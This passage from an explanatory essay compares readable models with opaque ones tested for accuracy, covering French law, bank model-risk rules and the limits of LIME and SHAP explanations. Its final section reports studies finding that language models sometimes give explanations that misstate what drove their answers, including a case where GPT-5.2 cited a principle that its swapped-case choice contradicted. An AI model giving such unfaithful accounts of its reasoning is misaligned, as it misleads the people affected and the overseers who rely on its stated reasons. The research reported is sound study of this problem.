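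Rudin's group has tried to make part of the process readable. Its image networks compare parts of a picture with examples from training, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they are built from. A person can follow the final sum, but an ordinary deep network, which nobody can read, still calculates the similarities.

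Readable models are even harder to use for text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as a benefit claimant's employment status, and using a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by explicit probabilities, for the reasoning. He admits that translating between the two is unsolved. The division is still a good one, because a claimant can check whether "employed: yes" is correct.

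Many of the disputed decisions, including those on credit, benefits and teachers' ratings, use data in tables, so the problem with images doesn't justify using an unreadable model for them.

### How many terms can a person follow?

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about five to nine things at once. The five-line arrest table is within that limit, but the most accurate "readable" models aren't. With Erickson and colleagues' settings, an EBM that uses 20 facts could have 20 single-fact curves and nearly as many heat maps for pairs of facts. Dimitriadis and colleagues include every pair, which for 20 facts means 190 heat maps. Their results were worse when they used only single-fact curves. Part of the additive models' accuracy therefore comes from terms that make them harder to read.

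The limit of seven applies to what people can hold in their heads, and a reader with the formula on paper can do more. A tree with 256 leaves is too big to remember, but if it is balanced, each applicant's decision takes only eight questions. An applicant can also check a list of 20 contributions for one that looks wrong. A supervisor with a few seconds would need to predict how 20 curves and 190 heat maps will combine for somebody new, which is much harder. An auditor with a month could reasonably accept a larger model than a caseworker could.

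A curve can also mislead readers who fully understand it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that additive models are usually interpretable when their curves are few and smooth. Dimitriadis and colleagues found bends in some of their curves where they had no data. They plot the number of cases behind each part of a curve, and every organisation that publishes a curve should do the same.

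### The French rule

French law comes close to requiring readable models from public authorities. In January 2018 a National Assembly committee adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018) to a data protection bill. The amendment requires an authority to control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to them.

Senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which upheld these provisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*. The Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, or solely on one whose workings the authority can't disclose because of a protected secret.

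Read literally, the ban covers systems that keep learning while in use. A neural network that an authority trains once, tests and then freezes doesn't revise its own rules. The duty to explain in detail would still apply, though, and would be hard to meet for a network with thousands of interacting weights.

The Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a 2017 decree impose a related duty. When an algorithm contributes to a decision about a person, that person can ask how much it contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights it applied to their case. Authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online, subject to certain conditions. An authority that uses a points table can answer such a request in two lines, while one that uses a network like the lender's could at best give the weighted sum that holds for that person.

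A 2018 French law limited what universities must disclose about the algorithms they may use to help sort applications. A students' union, UNEF, challenged the law. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Council upheld the law with a reservation. Once admissions are over, universities must publish the criteria they used and say how far they relied on algorithms, but they need not publish the algorithms themselves.

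The ban also doesn't apply when a decision is based only partly on an algorithm. France's family benefits fund uses a statistical score to choose which claimants to check, and an official then decides whether they owe money. An authority can therefore keep an unreadable model if an official makes the final decision, though it may still have to tell the person affected which parameters and weights it used.

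## The view that testing matters more than explanation

Requiring automated decisions to come from readable models leads to more errors wherever an unreadable model is more accurate. Suppose the best readable model misses 60 cancers in every 10,000 scans and a neural network misses 40. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 20 cancers it could have found. People who think testing matters more than explanation would let the hospital use the network, provided somebody keeps measuring how often it is wrong and for which patients.

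Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. For some decisions, a complex model makes fewer errors than any readable one.
2. Nobody can explain such a model faithfully, meaning in a way that accurately reflects what it computed.
3. An unfaithful explanation may persuade people that a wrong decision is right.
4. Tests can measure how often a model is wrong without anyone explaining it.
5. Therefore, for these decisions, testing protects people better than explanation does.

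Some explanations of complex models, including some counterfactuals, are faithful, so the argument for testing over explanation is strongest against accounts of how a model arrived at its output.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin and lithium worked, even though they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain and still don't know exactly why lithium steadies patients' moods.

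Theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work.

London's argument runs roughly like this:

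1. Medicine knows too little about causes for explanations to be a reliable guide to what works.
2. It therefore rightly accepts some treatments because trials show that they work.
3. An accurate but opaque model is like a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows.
4. So medicine should judge the model by trials too.

Unless readability brings benefits that make up for the extra errors, London considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

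The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy depends on the local scanners, patients and record-keeping. A model's success in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next than a drug's would be. London allows for this by asking developers to validate a model on several datasets, compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep auditing it afterwards. London also says doctors should use the model only for the specific task on which it has been validated. Anyone who cites London in defence of an opaque model should have to produce evidence of this kind.

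### What people want explanations for

Maya Krishnan's argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020) isn't specific to medicine:

1. People want interpretable models for the sake of other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying decisions.
2. There are often other ways to achieve those goals.
3. So interpretability should be one possible tool and not a requirement in itself.

An auditor can test a network for discrimination, for example, by comparing its error rates for men and women, without reading any of its weights. If the rates differ, separate thresholds for men and women can narrow the gap, as they did in the heart-attack models.

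However, the argument has to succeed separately for each goal. Tests can measure bias, but they don't show an applicant which entry in their file to dispute. Krishnan's conclusion is modest enough to allow for this. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes the concession that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

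Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of single medical predictions can do harm. Suppose a network reports pneumonia and a heat map highlights part of the patient's right lung. The doctor may assume that the network found what a radiologist would look for there, such as a cloudy patch. But the map shows only which area mattered. The network may have responded to the edge of the heart, or to a texture that the scanner produced. Their argument is that:

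1. Explanations of this kind leave out what the model found and whether it was medically relevant.
2. Doctors fill that gap with their own assumptions, which can make a bad prediction look sensible.
3. So doctors shouldn't use these explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction about one patient, and hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead.

Heat maps may not even highlight the right area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven ways of producing them, and all seven located abnormalities significantly worse than human experts did. (The networks may be partly to blame for that, as well as the maps.)

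Explanations can still help auditors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to monitor systems for flaws and biases. If 300 of 1,000 heat maps highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an engineer has good reason to investigate, even if no single map is reliable.

### The call to move beyond explainable AI

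Ghassemi is also one of nearly 50 researchers behind a broader attack on the field. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that attempts to explain black boxes after the fact rest on paradoxes and false assumptions, so reforming them may only add to the confusion. They propose four things instead:

- "Interactive AI", in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance under agreed protocols
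- "AI epistemology", which would give the field more rigorous scientific foundations
- "User-sensible AI", meaning systems designed for particular groups of users, with experts as intermediaries
- "Model-centred interpretability", the technical study of how models work, without any claim that the results explain the outside world

Certification is the most relevant of these to the law. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust in a system, which is psychological confidence, from reliance on it. Reliance rests on consistent performance and doesn't require understanding, as when patients rely on scanners.

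But certifiers need outcomes they can check. A biopsy can show whether a network was right about a tumour. If a hiring model rejects an applicant as a likely poor performer, the company never finds out how that person would have done in the job.

### What the testing consists of

The basic method is a held-out test. The lender sets aside, say, 10,000 past loans that its network never sees in training, and compares the network's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training data, but it can't detect wrongful refusals, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the applicants the network would refuse, and see who repays. This costs money, but no other part of the programme directly measures the harm refused applicants complain about.

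In a stress test, the lender deliberately makes conditions harder. It might use records from a recession, delete some entries, or enter incomes in the wrong currency.

The lender also needs separate error rates for different groups, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. A network that is wrong about 5% of 10,000 borrowers could be wrong about 4% of the 9,500 who were born in the country and 24% of the 500 who were not (380 errors plus 120).

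After launch, the lender has to watch for drift, a change in the applicants or in the way their circumstances relate to repayment. Repayments take months or years to come in, so analysts also monitor the applications themselves. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands and adds up this quantity for every band:

(share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

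Suppose 70% of applicants used to have no missed payments, 20% had one, and 10% had two or more, and those shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The index is 0.015 + 0.011 + 0.020, or about 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable, so this shift would count as stable even though the share with two or more missed payments has risen by half.

An incident log records complaints, overrides and confirmed errors so that reviewers can notice patterns the planned tests missed. An outside audit checks the lender's choice of tests. An auditor who wrote a second program from the lender's two-fact formula and recomputed a few dozen cases would soon find the double-counted missed payments, much as Civio found errors in Spain's electricity discount.

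### How many cases rule out a rare error?

Some errors are so rare that a test may not include any. Suppose a hospital tries a system on 3,000 independent cases and it never fails. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

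The bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the hospital would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If the 3,000 X-rays came from only 100 patients, they might be worth little more than 100 cases, and the bound could be as high as 3%.
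- The test cases have the same mix as the cases in real use. Even then, the bound is an average. If 60 of the 3,000 patients have a particular condition, the bound for them is only about 1 in 20.
- The system stays the same. After an update, the hospital has to start counting again.
- The testers recognise every failure. If they would notice only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.
- The hospital chose the number of cases in advance and didn't use those cases to improve the system.

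A large lender can collect 3,000 cases quickly, but bounding the failure rate at 1 in a million takes about 3 million cases without a failure. A bound of 1 in a billion, the scale aviation uses for catastrophic failures, takes about 3 billion. Testing alone is therefore much better at controlling common errors than at ruling out rare disasters.

### How bank regulators treat models that are hard to explain

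Banks have worked for many years with rules on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed such rules in five countries. The paper gives their own views, though the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published it.

They found that many of the rules assume explainability without mentioning it. Under these rules, boards should understand models well enough to challenge them, developers should document the theory and logic, and independent validators should judge whether the design is sound. A bank could do all this for the lender's two-fact formula but would struggle with a deep network. Because the rules also require the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models and count complexity towards risk, they make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

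Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing some complex models that fall short of the explainability standard if their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. Banks using such a model would have to test its stability frequently, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and install "circuit breakers" that halt it in extreme conditions. The exception would apply only where the shortfall in explainability is limited, which probably rules out large language models for important decisions.

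They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because a model that underestimates risk may leave the bank with too little to survive its losses. One option is a stricter "output floor", which limits the damage from an error even if nobody finds it. Under the international Basel III standards, once fully phased in, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €10 billion and the bank's models give €6 billion, the bank must use €7.25 billion. A floor of 85% would raise that to €8.5 billion.

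American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. That would include the lender's network but not a program of fixed rules like Spain's BOSCO. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

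The accounting firm KPMG summarises validators' duties as comparing a model's results with real outcomes and checking whether its design is sound. Measures of interpretability are one part of the design check. This is close to Krishnan's position that interpretability is one tool among several.

However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and the OCC says banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. The case for testing over explanation depends on someone requiring the tests, which the agencies have chosen not to do here.

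Examiners have other ways to ask about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC (2026) has produced a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework's sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, but none is named after explainability.

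Regulators elsewhere put more emphasis on understanding. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, as of September 2025 the European Banking Authority wanted banks to balance performance against explainability and avoid unnecessary complexity. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority counted a lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates went furthest, ruling that a bought-in model is not fit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. The EU AI Act's postponed duties for credit scoring cover accuracy, robustness and record-keeping as well as transparency.

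### Conditions that nobody thought to test

Critics reply that tests cover only the conditions that somebody foresaw. Their best example is a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

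An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, because the held-out records contained the same pattern. The researchers found it because a readable model trained on the same data had learned the same rule, and doctors could see that the rule made no sense as a guide to treatment.

London answers that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without validating it for that decision. That is correct, but somebody has to notice the difference between the prediction and the decision before they can design the right test. A trial that sent patients home based on the network's predictions might have found the error only after some of them died.

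In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote likewise considers opacity a problem in medicine, partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work beyond its original data. But after-the-fact explanations are a doubtful remedy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that people often turn to them for reassurance when a model meets unfamiliar data, although the explanations can be unstable. The pneumonia case supports reading a simple model alongside the complex one more than it supports attaching an explanation to every prediction.

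### From a good average to one person

Another reply is that a correct average doesn't justify a decision about an individual. If nearly all the prisoners in a yard joined an attack on a guard, no reasonable court would convict a prisoner just for having been in the yard, as the Prindle Institute (2020) points out. Similarly, even if 99% of the people examined by a machine have tuberculosis, a doctor shouldn't diagnose someone with it just because the machine examined them.

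Most models have more evidence than this, since they use the person's own record or scan. But a benefits office that knows only that its model is right 99% of the time is in much the same position as the court. How much that matters depends on the decision. Insurers set prices using averages, and few people think this wrongs each customer. Accusing someone of fraud is different because it blames them for a specific act, and a low error rate is no evidence that they did it.

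### Reasons for the person refused

Someone who accepts that a lender's neural network is usually right may still want to know why it refused them a loan. One objection to relying on testing is that applicants are owed reasons and can't contest a refusal without them.

Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that explainability should be a moral or legal requirement only if explanations can guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgements such as blame. They think the prevailing methods often can't do these things. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen add that after-the-fact methods provide at most a justification for a decision, whereas an effective explanation would give the reason that actually led to it.

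Defenders of testing can use this criticism, but the lender still owes the applicant the real reason. A lender that can't give it could use a readable model, or have a person make the decision and answer for it.

Test results are a better basis for using an opaque system when its output doesn't settle a decision against someone. A hospital can use a network to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, because the radiologist will still read every scan and can tell each patient what it shows. A benefits office that stops someone's payments on a network's advice has to give that person a reason, and the network's error rate doesn't explain the decision in their case.

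## What after-the-fact explanations reveal about a model

An error rate does not explain a particular decision, so an organisation that uses a neural network usually gets its reasons from a second program, which runs after the model has produced its output and estimates which facts mattered. People who want individual decisions explained often rely on these programs, while people who would allow only readable models distrust them. Their disagreement is partly technical, because it depends on what someone can validly conclude about the model from one of these explanations.

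### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of feature attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces the model with a simple formula that imitates it near one case. To explain a loan refusal, LIME

1. creates several thousand altered versions of the applicant's data
2. runs the model on each version
3. gives each version a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real applicant and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance
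4. picks a few facts and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs, so that the squared errors, multiplied by the weights from step 3, add up to as little as possible.

LIME explains a model's prediction with a weighted sum. It doesn't use the model's parameters, so it works on any model, and it can expose faults that an ordinary test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified forum messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

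With a very small σ, LIME would recover the weighted sum that the lender's network applies to this applicant and to people almost identical to them. With a larger σ, it would blend the sums that apply to many different people. Both are reasonable descriptions of the network, but they can give a missed payment quite different weights.

SHAP has a more principled basis. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant and the winnings are the model's output. For any subset S of the facts, SHAP keeps the applicant's real values for S, fills in the rest from other people's records, and averages the model's outputs. If that average is v(S) and there are d facts, the share of fact i is

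φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when fact i joins the subset. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the facts could join.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of explaining an output as a sum of shares, one for each fact, has all three of these properties. The shares and the average output add up to the actual output. A missing fact gets no share. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its share doesn't fall.

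For a plain weighted sum, a fact's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the lender's applicants earn 45,000 euros and have missed 0.5 payments on average. For the refused applicant with 30,000 euros and two missed payments, the share for income is 0.04 × (30 − 45) = −0.6 and the share for missed payments is −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2. Adding these to the average score of 0.4 gives the applicant's score of −1.4. But if the lender filled in the missing facts only from people who also earn 30,000 euros, the share for income would be zero, and the letter would no longer mention income even though the model was the same.

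### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender uses only two yes-or-no facts, a permanent job (x₁) and a clean payment record (x₂), and writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. Among past applicants, the two facts are like independent flips of a fair coin. The lender could be using either of these models:

f = x₁ × x₂

g = −0.5 + 0.75 × x₁ + 0.75 × x₂

Both f and g output 1 for an applicant who has the job and the clean record. Under f, the average output is 0.25, since one applicant in four has both. Filling in the job raises it to 0.5, and then filling in the record raises it to 1. The job therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages 0.375. The record likewise gets 0.375. Under g, the average output is again 0.25, and each fact always adds 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375, so the two explanations are identical.

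Now suppose the applicant keeps the job but misses a payment. Model f outputs 0 and model g outputs 0.25. If the lender approves anyone who scores 0.2 or more, it would refuse this applicant using f and approve them using g. Nobody could have predicted the decision from the explanation, because the explanation did not identify the equation.

Many other models would have produced the same shares. For any number t, SHAP gives 0.375 and 0.375 for this applicant if the model outputs 1 for people with both facts, t for people with exactly one, and −2t for people with neither. Model f has t = 0, and model g has t = 0.25.

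The explanation does rule out a model that treats people with only the job differently from people with only the clean record. A second explanation, for somebody with only the job, would distinguish f from g (the shares would be 0.125 and −0.375 under f, and 0.375 and −0.375 under g). Running the model on that person's data would also distinguish them, and is simpler.

### When an explanation rules something out

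Two yes-or-no facts allow only four kinds of applicant, so a few explanations are enough to determine the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the model can be far more complicated in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they first released in 2025 and revised in November 2026.

They start from what the applicant already knows. Let F be all the models the lender might be using, f the one it does use, and x₀ the applicant's data. Then

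- F_predict contains every model in F that gives the applicant the same output as f
- F_explain contains every model in F_predict that would also come with the same explanation.

We then draw a random sample of n other people and list every pattern of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that F_explain can produce fewer patterns than F_predict. It is uninformative if the two lists are practically certain to be the same, however large the sample. In that case, the applicant can't conclude anything for certain about how the model would treat anyone in the sample, beyond what they knew from their own result.

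Günther and colleagues proved results about four kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each fact changes slightly. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 40,000 euros and at least one missed payment", together with its precision, which is the share of people matching the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
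|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the gradient is bounded and can't change quickly, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | the tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions after all |
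| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a limited depth, or the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that an applicant's shares depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one fact. When facts such as income can take any value, a random sample will contain no exact matches. A deep enough decision tree can therefore isolate each person in the sample in a tiny region of the input space and give them any output without changing the applicant's shares.

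Even for an additive model, a SHAP explanation may not show how the output would change if the applicant's values were slightly different. SHAP correctly reports the height of each curve at the applicant's own values, measured from the curve's average. But if a curve can jump anywhere, knowing its height at 30,000 euros doesn't help predict its height at 30,100.

Counterfactuals reveal more about a model when the lender can guarantee that no approval is nearer than the one given. The refused applicant's nearest approval required having no missed payments, at a distance of 2. With that guarantee, the applicant would know that earning 39,000 euros with one missed payment, at a distance of 1.9, would also have led to refusal. Most software only searches for a nearby approval and can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

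The negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), so collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem.

These theorems concern only what people can rule out with certainty, so an applicant who thinks the lender's model is probably smooth may still learn something from a gradient. The negative results also don't strictly apply to the lender's network, because the theorems allow models of unlimited complexity and the network has a fixed size. But the limits that size imposes may be too loose to help anyone reading a letter. An explanation only has to rule out one pattern in one small region to count as "informative". Günther and colleagues call being informative necessary but not sufficient, and they still think explanations are useful for finding bugs.

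### Whether a higher income would help

An applicant who reads that income had a share of −0.6 will probably assume that earning more would raise the score. That is true of the lender's two-fact formula, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it need not be true of more flexible models.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the facts add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one fact, each fact gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the person's own case.

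Now imagine any test that looks only at the attribution and guesses whether raising income slightly would raise or lower the output. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across the models of one kind, and its specificity is its lowest chance across the models of the other kind. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and so reaches the limit. The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant, which can give income any share without changing how the model behaves near the applicant. So for every possible share, there is one model in which extra income helps and another in which it hurts.

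This is a worst case, and a trained network might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could identify which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a given fact. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients were sometimes much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

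*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a milder result. It compared LIME and SHAP attributions for pairs of similarly accurate models with how the models responded when the facts changed. For each method, about 14% of the pairs that could be checked failed, although both methods mostly identified the top facts correctly. An attribution may therefore show fairly well which facts mattered but still be a poor guide to how the model would respond if those facts changed.

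The alternative is to run the model. For a model that uses ten facts and whose output can't change faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would show whether changing a fact by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This test produces no false positives and detects more than 90% of the cases in which the output does move. For the lender's network, 20,000 runs take about 109 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. A lender that wants to tell applicants what would change the decision therefore has little reason to infer it from SHAP.

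### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

The inventors of both methods accept much of Rudin's argument that a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

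If no formula as simple as the explanation can compute the same function as the model, the explanation must be wrong for at least one input.

A simplified explanation may be wrong only for inputs that are far from the applicant's or that describe nobody who exists. For example, the weighted sum that the lender's network reduces to for one applicant is exact for that applicant and for people almost identical to them, but it can be wrong for everyone else. It is also possible that a network with 5,569 parameters has learned something that a one-line formula could compute. In that case, a short and complete explanation exists, and the difficulty is finding it.

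### The cost of exact answers

SHAP's formula covers every subset of the facts, and the number of subsets doubles with each new fact. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out when a computer can find exact SHAP values without going through every subset. For linear models, single decision trees and sums of trees that predict a number, the time needed grows only as a power of the problem's size. For neural networks, and for groups of trees that vote on a class, the problem is NP-hard or harder, even in quite simple settings. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such problems, and most believe none exists.

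The difficulty of computing SHAP also depends on the version. The usual one fills in missing facts without regard to the facts it keeps. Another fills them in only from people who share the applicant's known values, and computing it can be NP-hard even for one decision tree. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies width as a central obstacle for "binarized" networks, a simplified kind of neural network.

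NP-hardness describes how the work grows as facts are added, so small cases can still be practical. The lender's 20 facts have about a million subsets. With 100 other people's records to fill in the facts missing from each subset, calculating exact shares would take about 105 million runs of the network, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes. With 40 facts, it would take about a million times as many.

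Popular software such as KernelSHAP therefore tries only a sample of the subsets, without a formal guarantee of accuracy. Faster computers would allow it to try more of them, but would not remove the limits proved by the theorems on informativeness, which already assume exact SHAP values.

### How much the answers vary

SHAP can give two different explanations of the same decision because it relies on sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same models' predictions, each time filling in missing facts from a different set of 100 records. For one type of neural network, on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked fact differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the most common top-ranked fact came first in 96–97% of runs.

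The shares barely moved, but several facts had similar shares, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Confident predictions weren't reliably more stable than doubtful ones.

Differences between SHAP runs matter most for American lenders, who must give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender that takes these from the top of a single run might give different reasons if it ran the program again. Fixing the random numbers would make the reasons match, but the choice between near-equal ones would still be arbitrary. SHAP compares the applicant with other people's records, and summarising those records into a few typical ones also made the runs agree. However, the top three facts then often differed from those obtained with the full training data.

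Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. On the 45,000-borrower dataset, one explanation took about ten seconds on a single graphics processor, so most lenders could run it five times. Repetition would matter even more for LIME. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs.

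Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). It also points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, an auditor should check that both methods explain the same output and fill in missing facts in the same way.

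*XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes differed on the direction in which a fact pushed the output, and it proposes putting more confidence in findings that all the methods share. This is a sensible way to catch the quirks of one method, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation has identified the model, because every exact version of SHAP described here would give models f and g the same shares.

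Explanations can also change when the lender replaces its model with an equally good one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP values can differ between types of model even when the models make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some of this is unavoidable when facts are correlated, as income and rent often are. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely on income and the other on rent. If the lender switches between them, a ranking of the two facts by importance must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid this only by leaving the two facts unranked. The proof doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed model, so it matters mainly to lenders that retrain often.

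### Reasons from a language model

If a benefits office asks a language model to assess a claim, the model will give a recommendation and a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Developers have found it hard to measure how often the two match. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful.

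Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposed a test based on prediction. They gave a model a description of a person, such as a patient, and recorded its answer and its explanation. A second model then had to guess how the first would answer for a similar person who differed in at most two facts. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is

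(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, achieving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. These explanations also helped more than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings. If so, Górski's idea of having a language model write up a different system's decisions would lose that advantage.

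However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

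When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble stating the most relevant considerations, and weren't generally hiding prejudice.

It is also unclear whether larger models give more faithful explanations. Explanations tended to improve with size in two families of open models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues had found that larger models were more faithful, while Matton and colleagues had found the reverse.

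Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers is practical but limited. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and language models as judges, treats prediction as a measure of how useful an explanation is. An explanation can help someone guess the next answer without describing the calculation that will produce it. Even a 5% chance of a thoroughly misleading explanation is high for a claimant, who sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

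### Cards that state what an explanation supports

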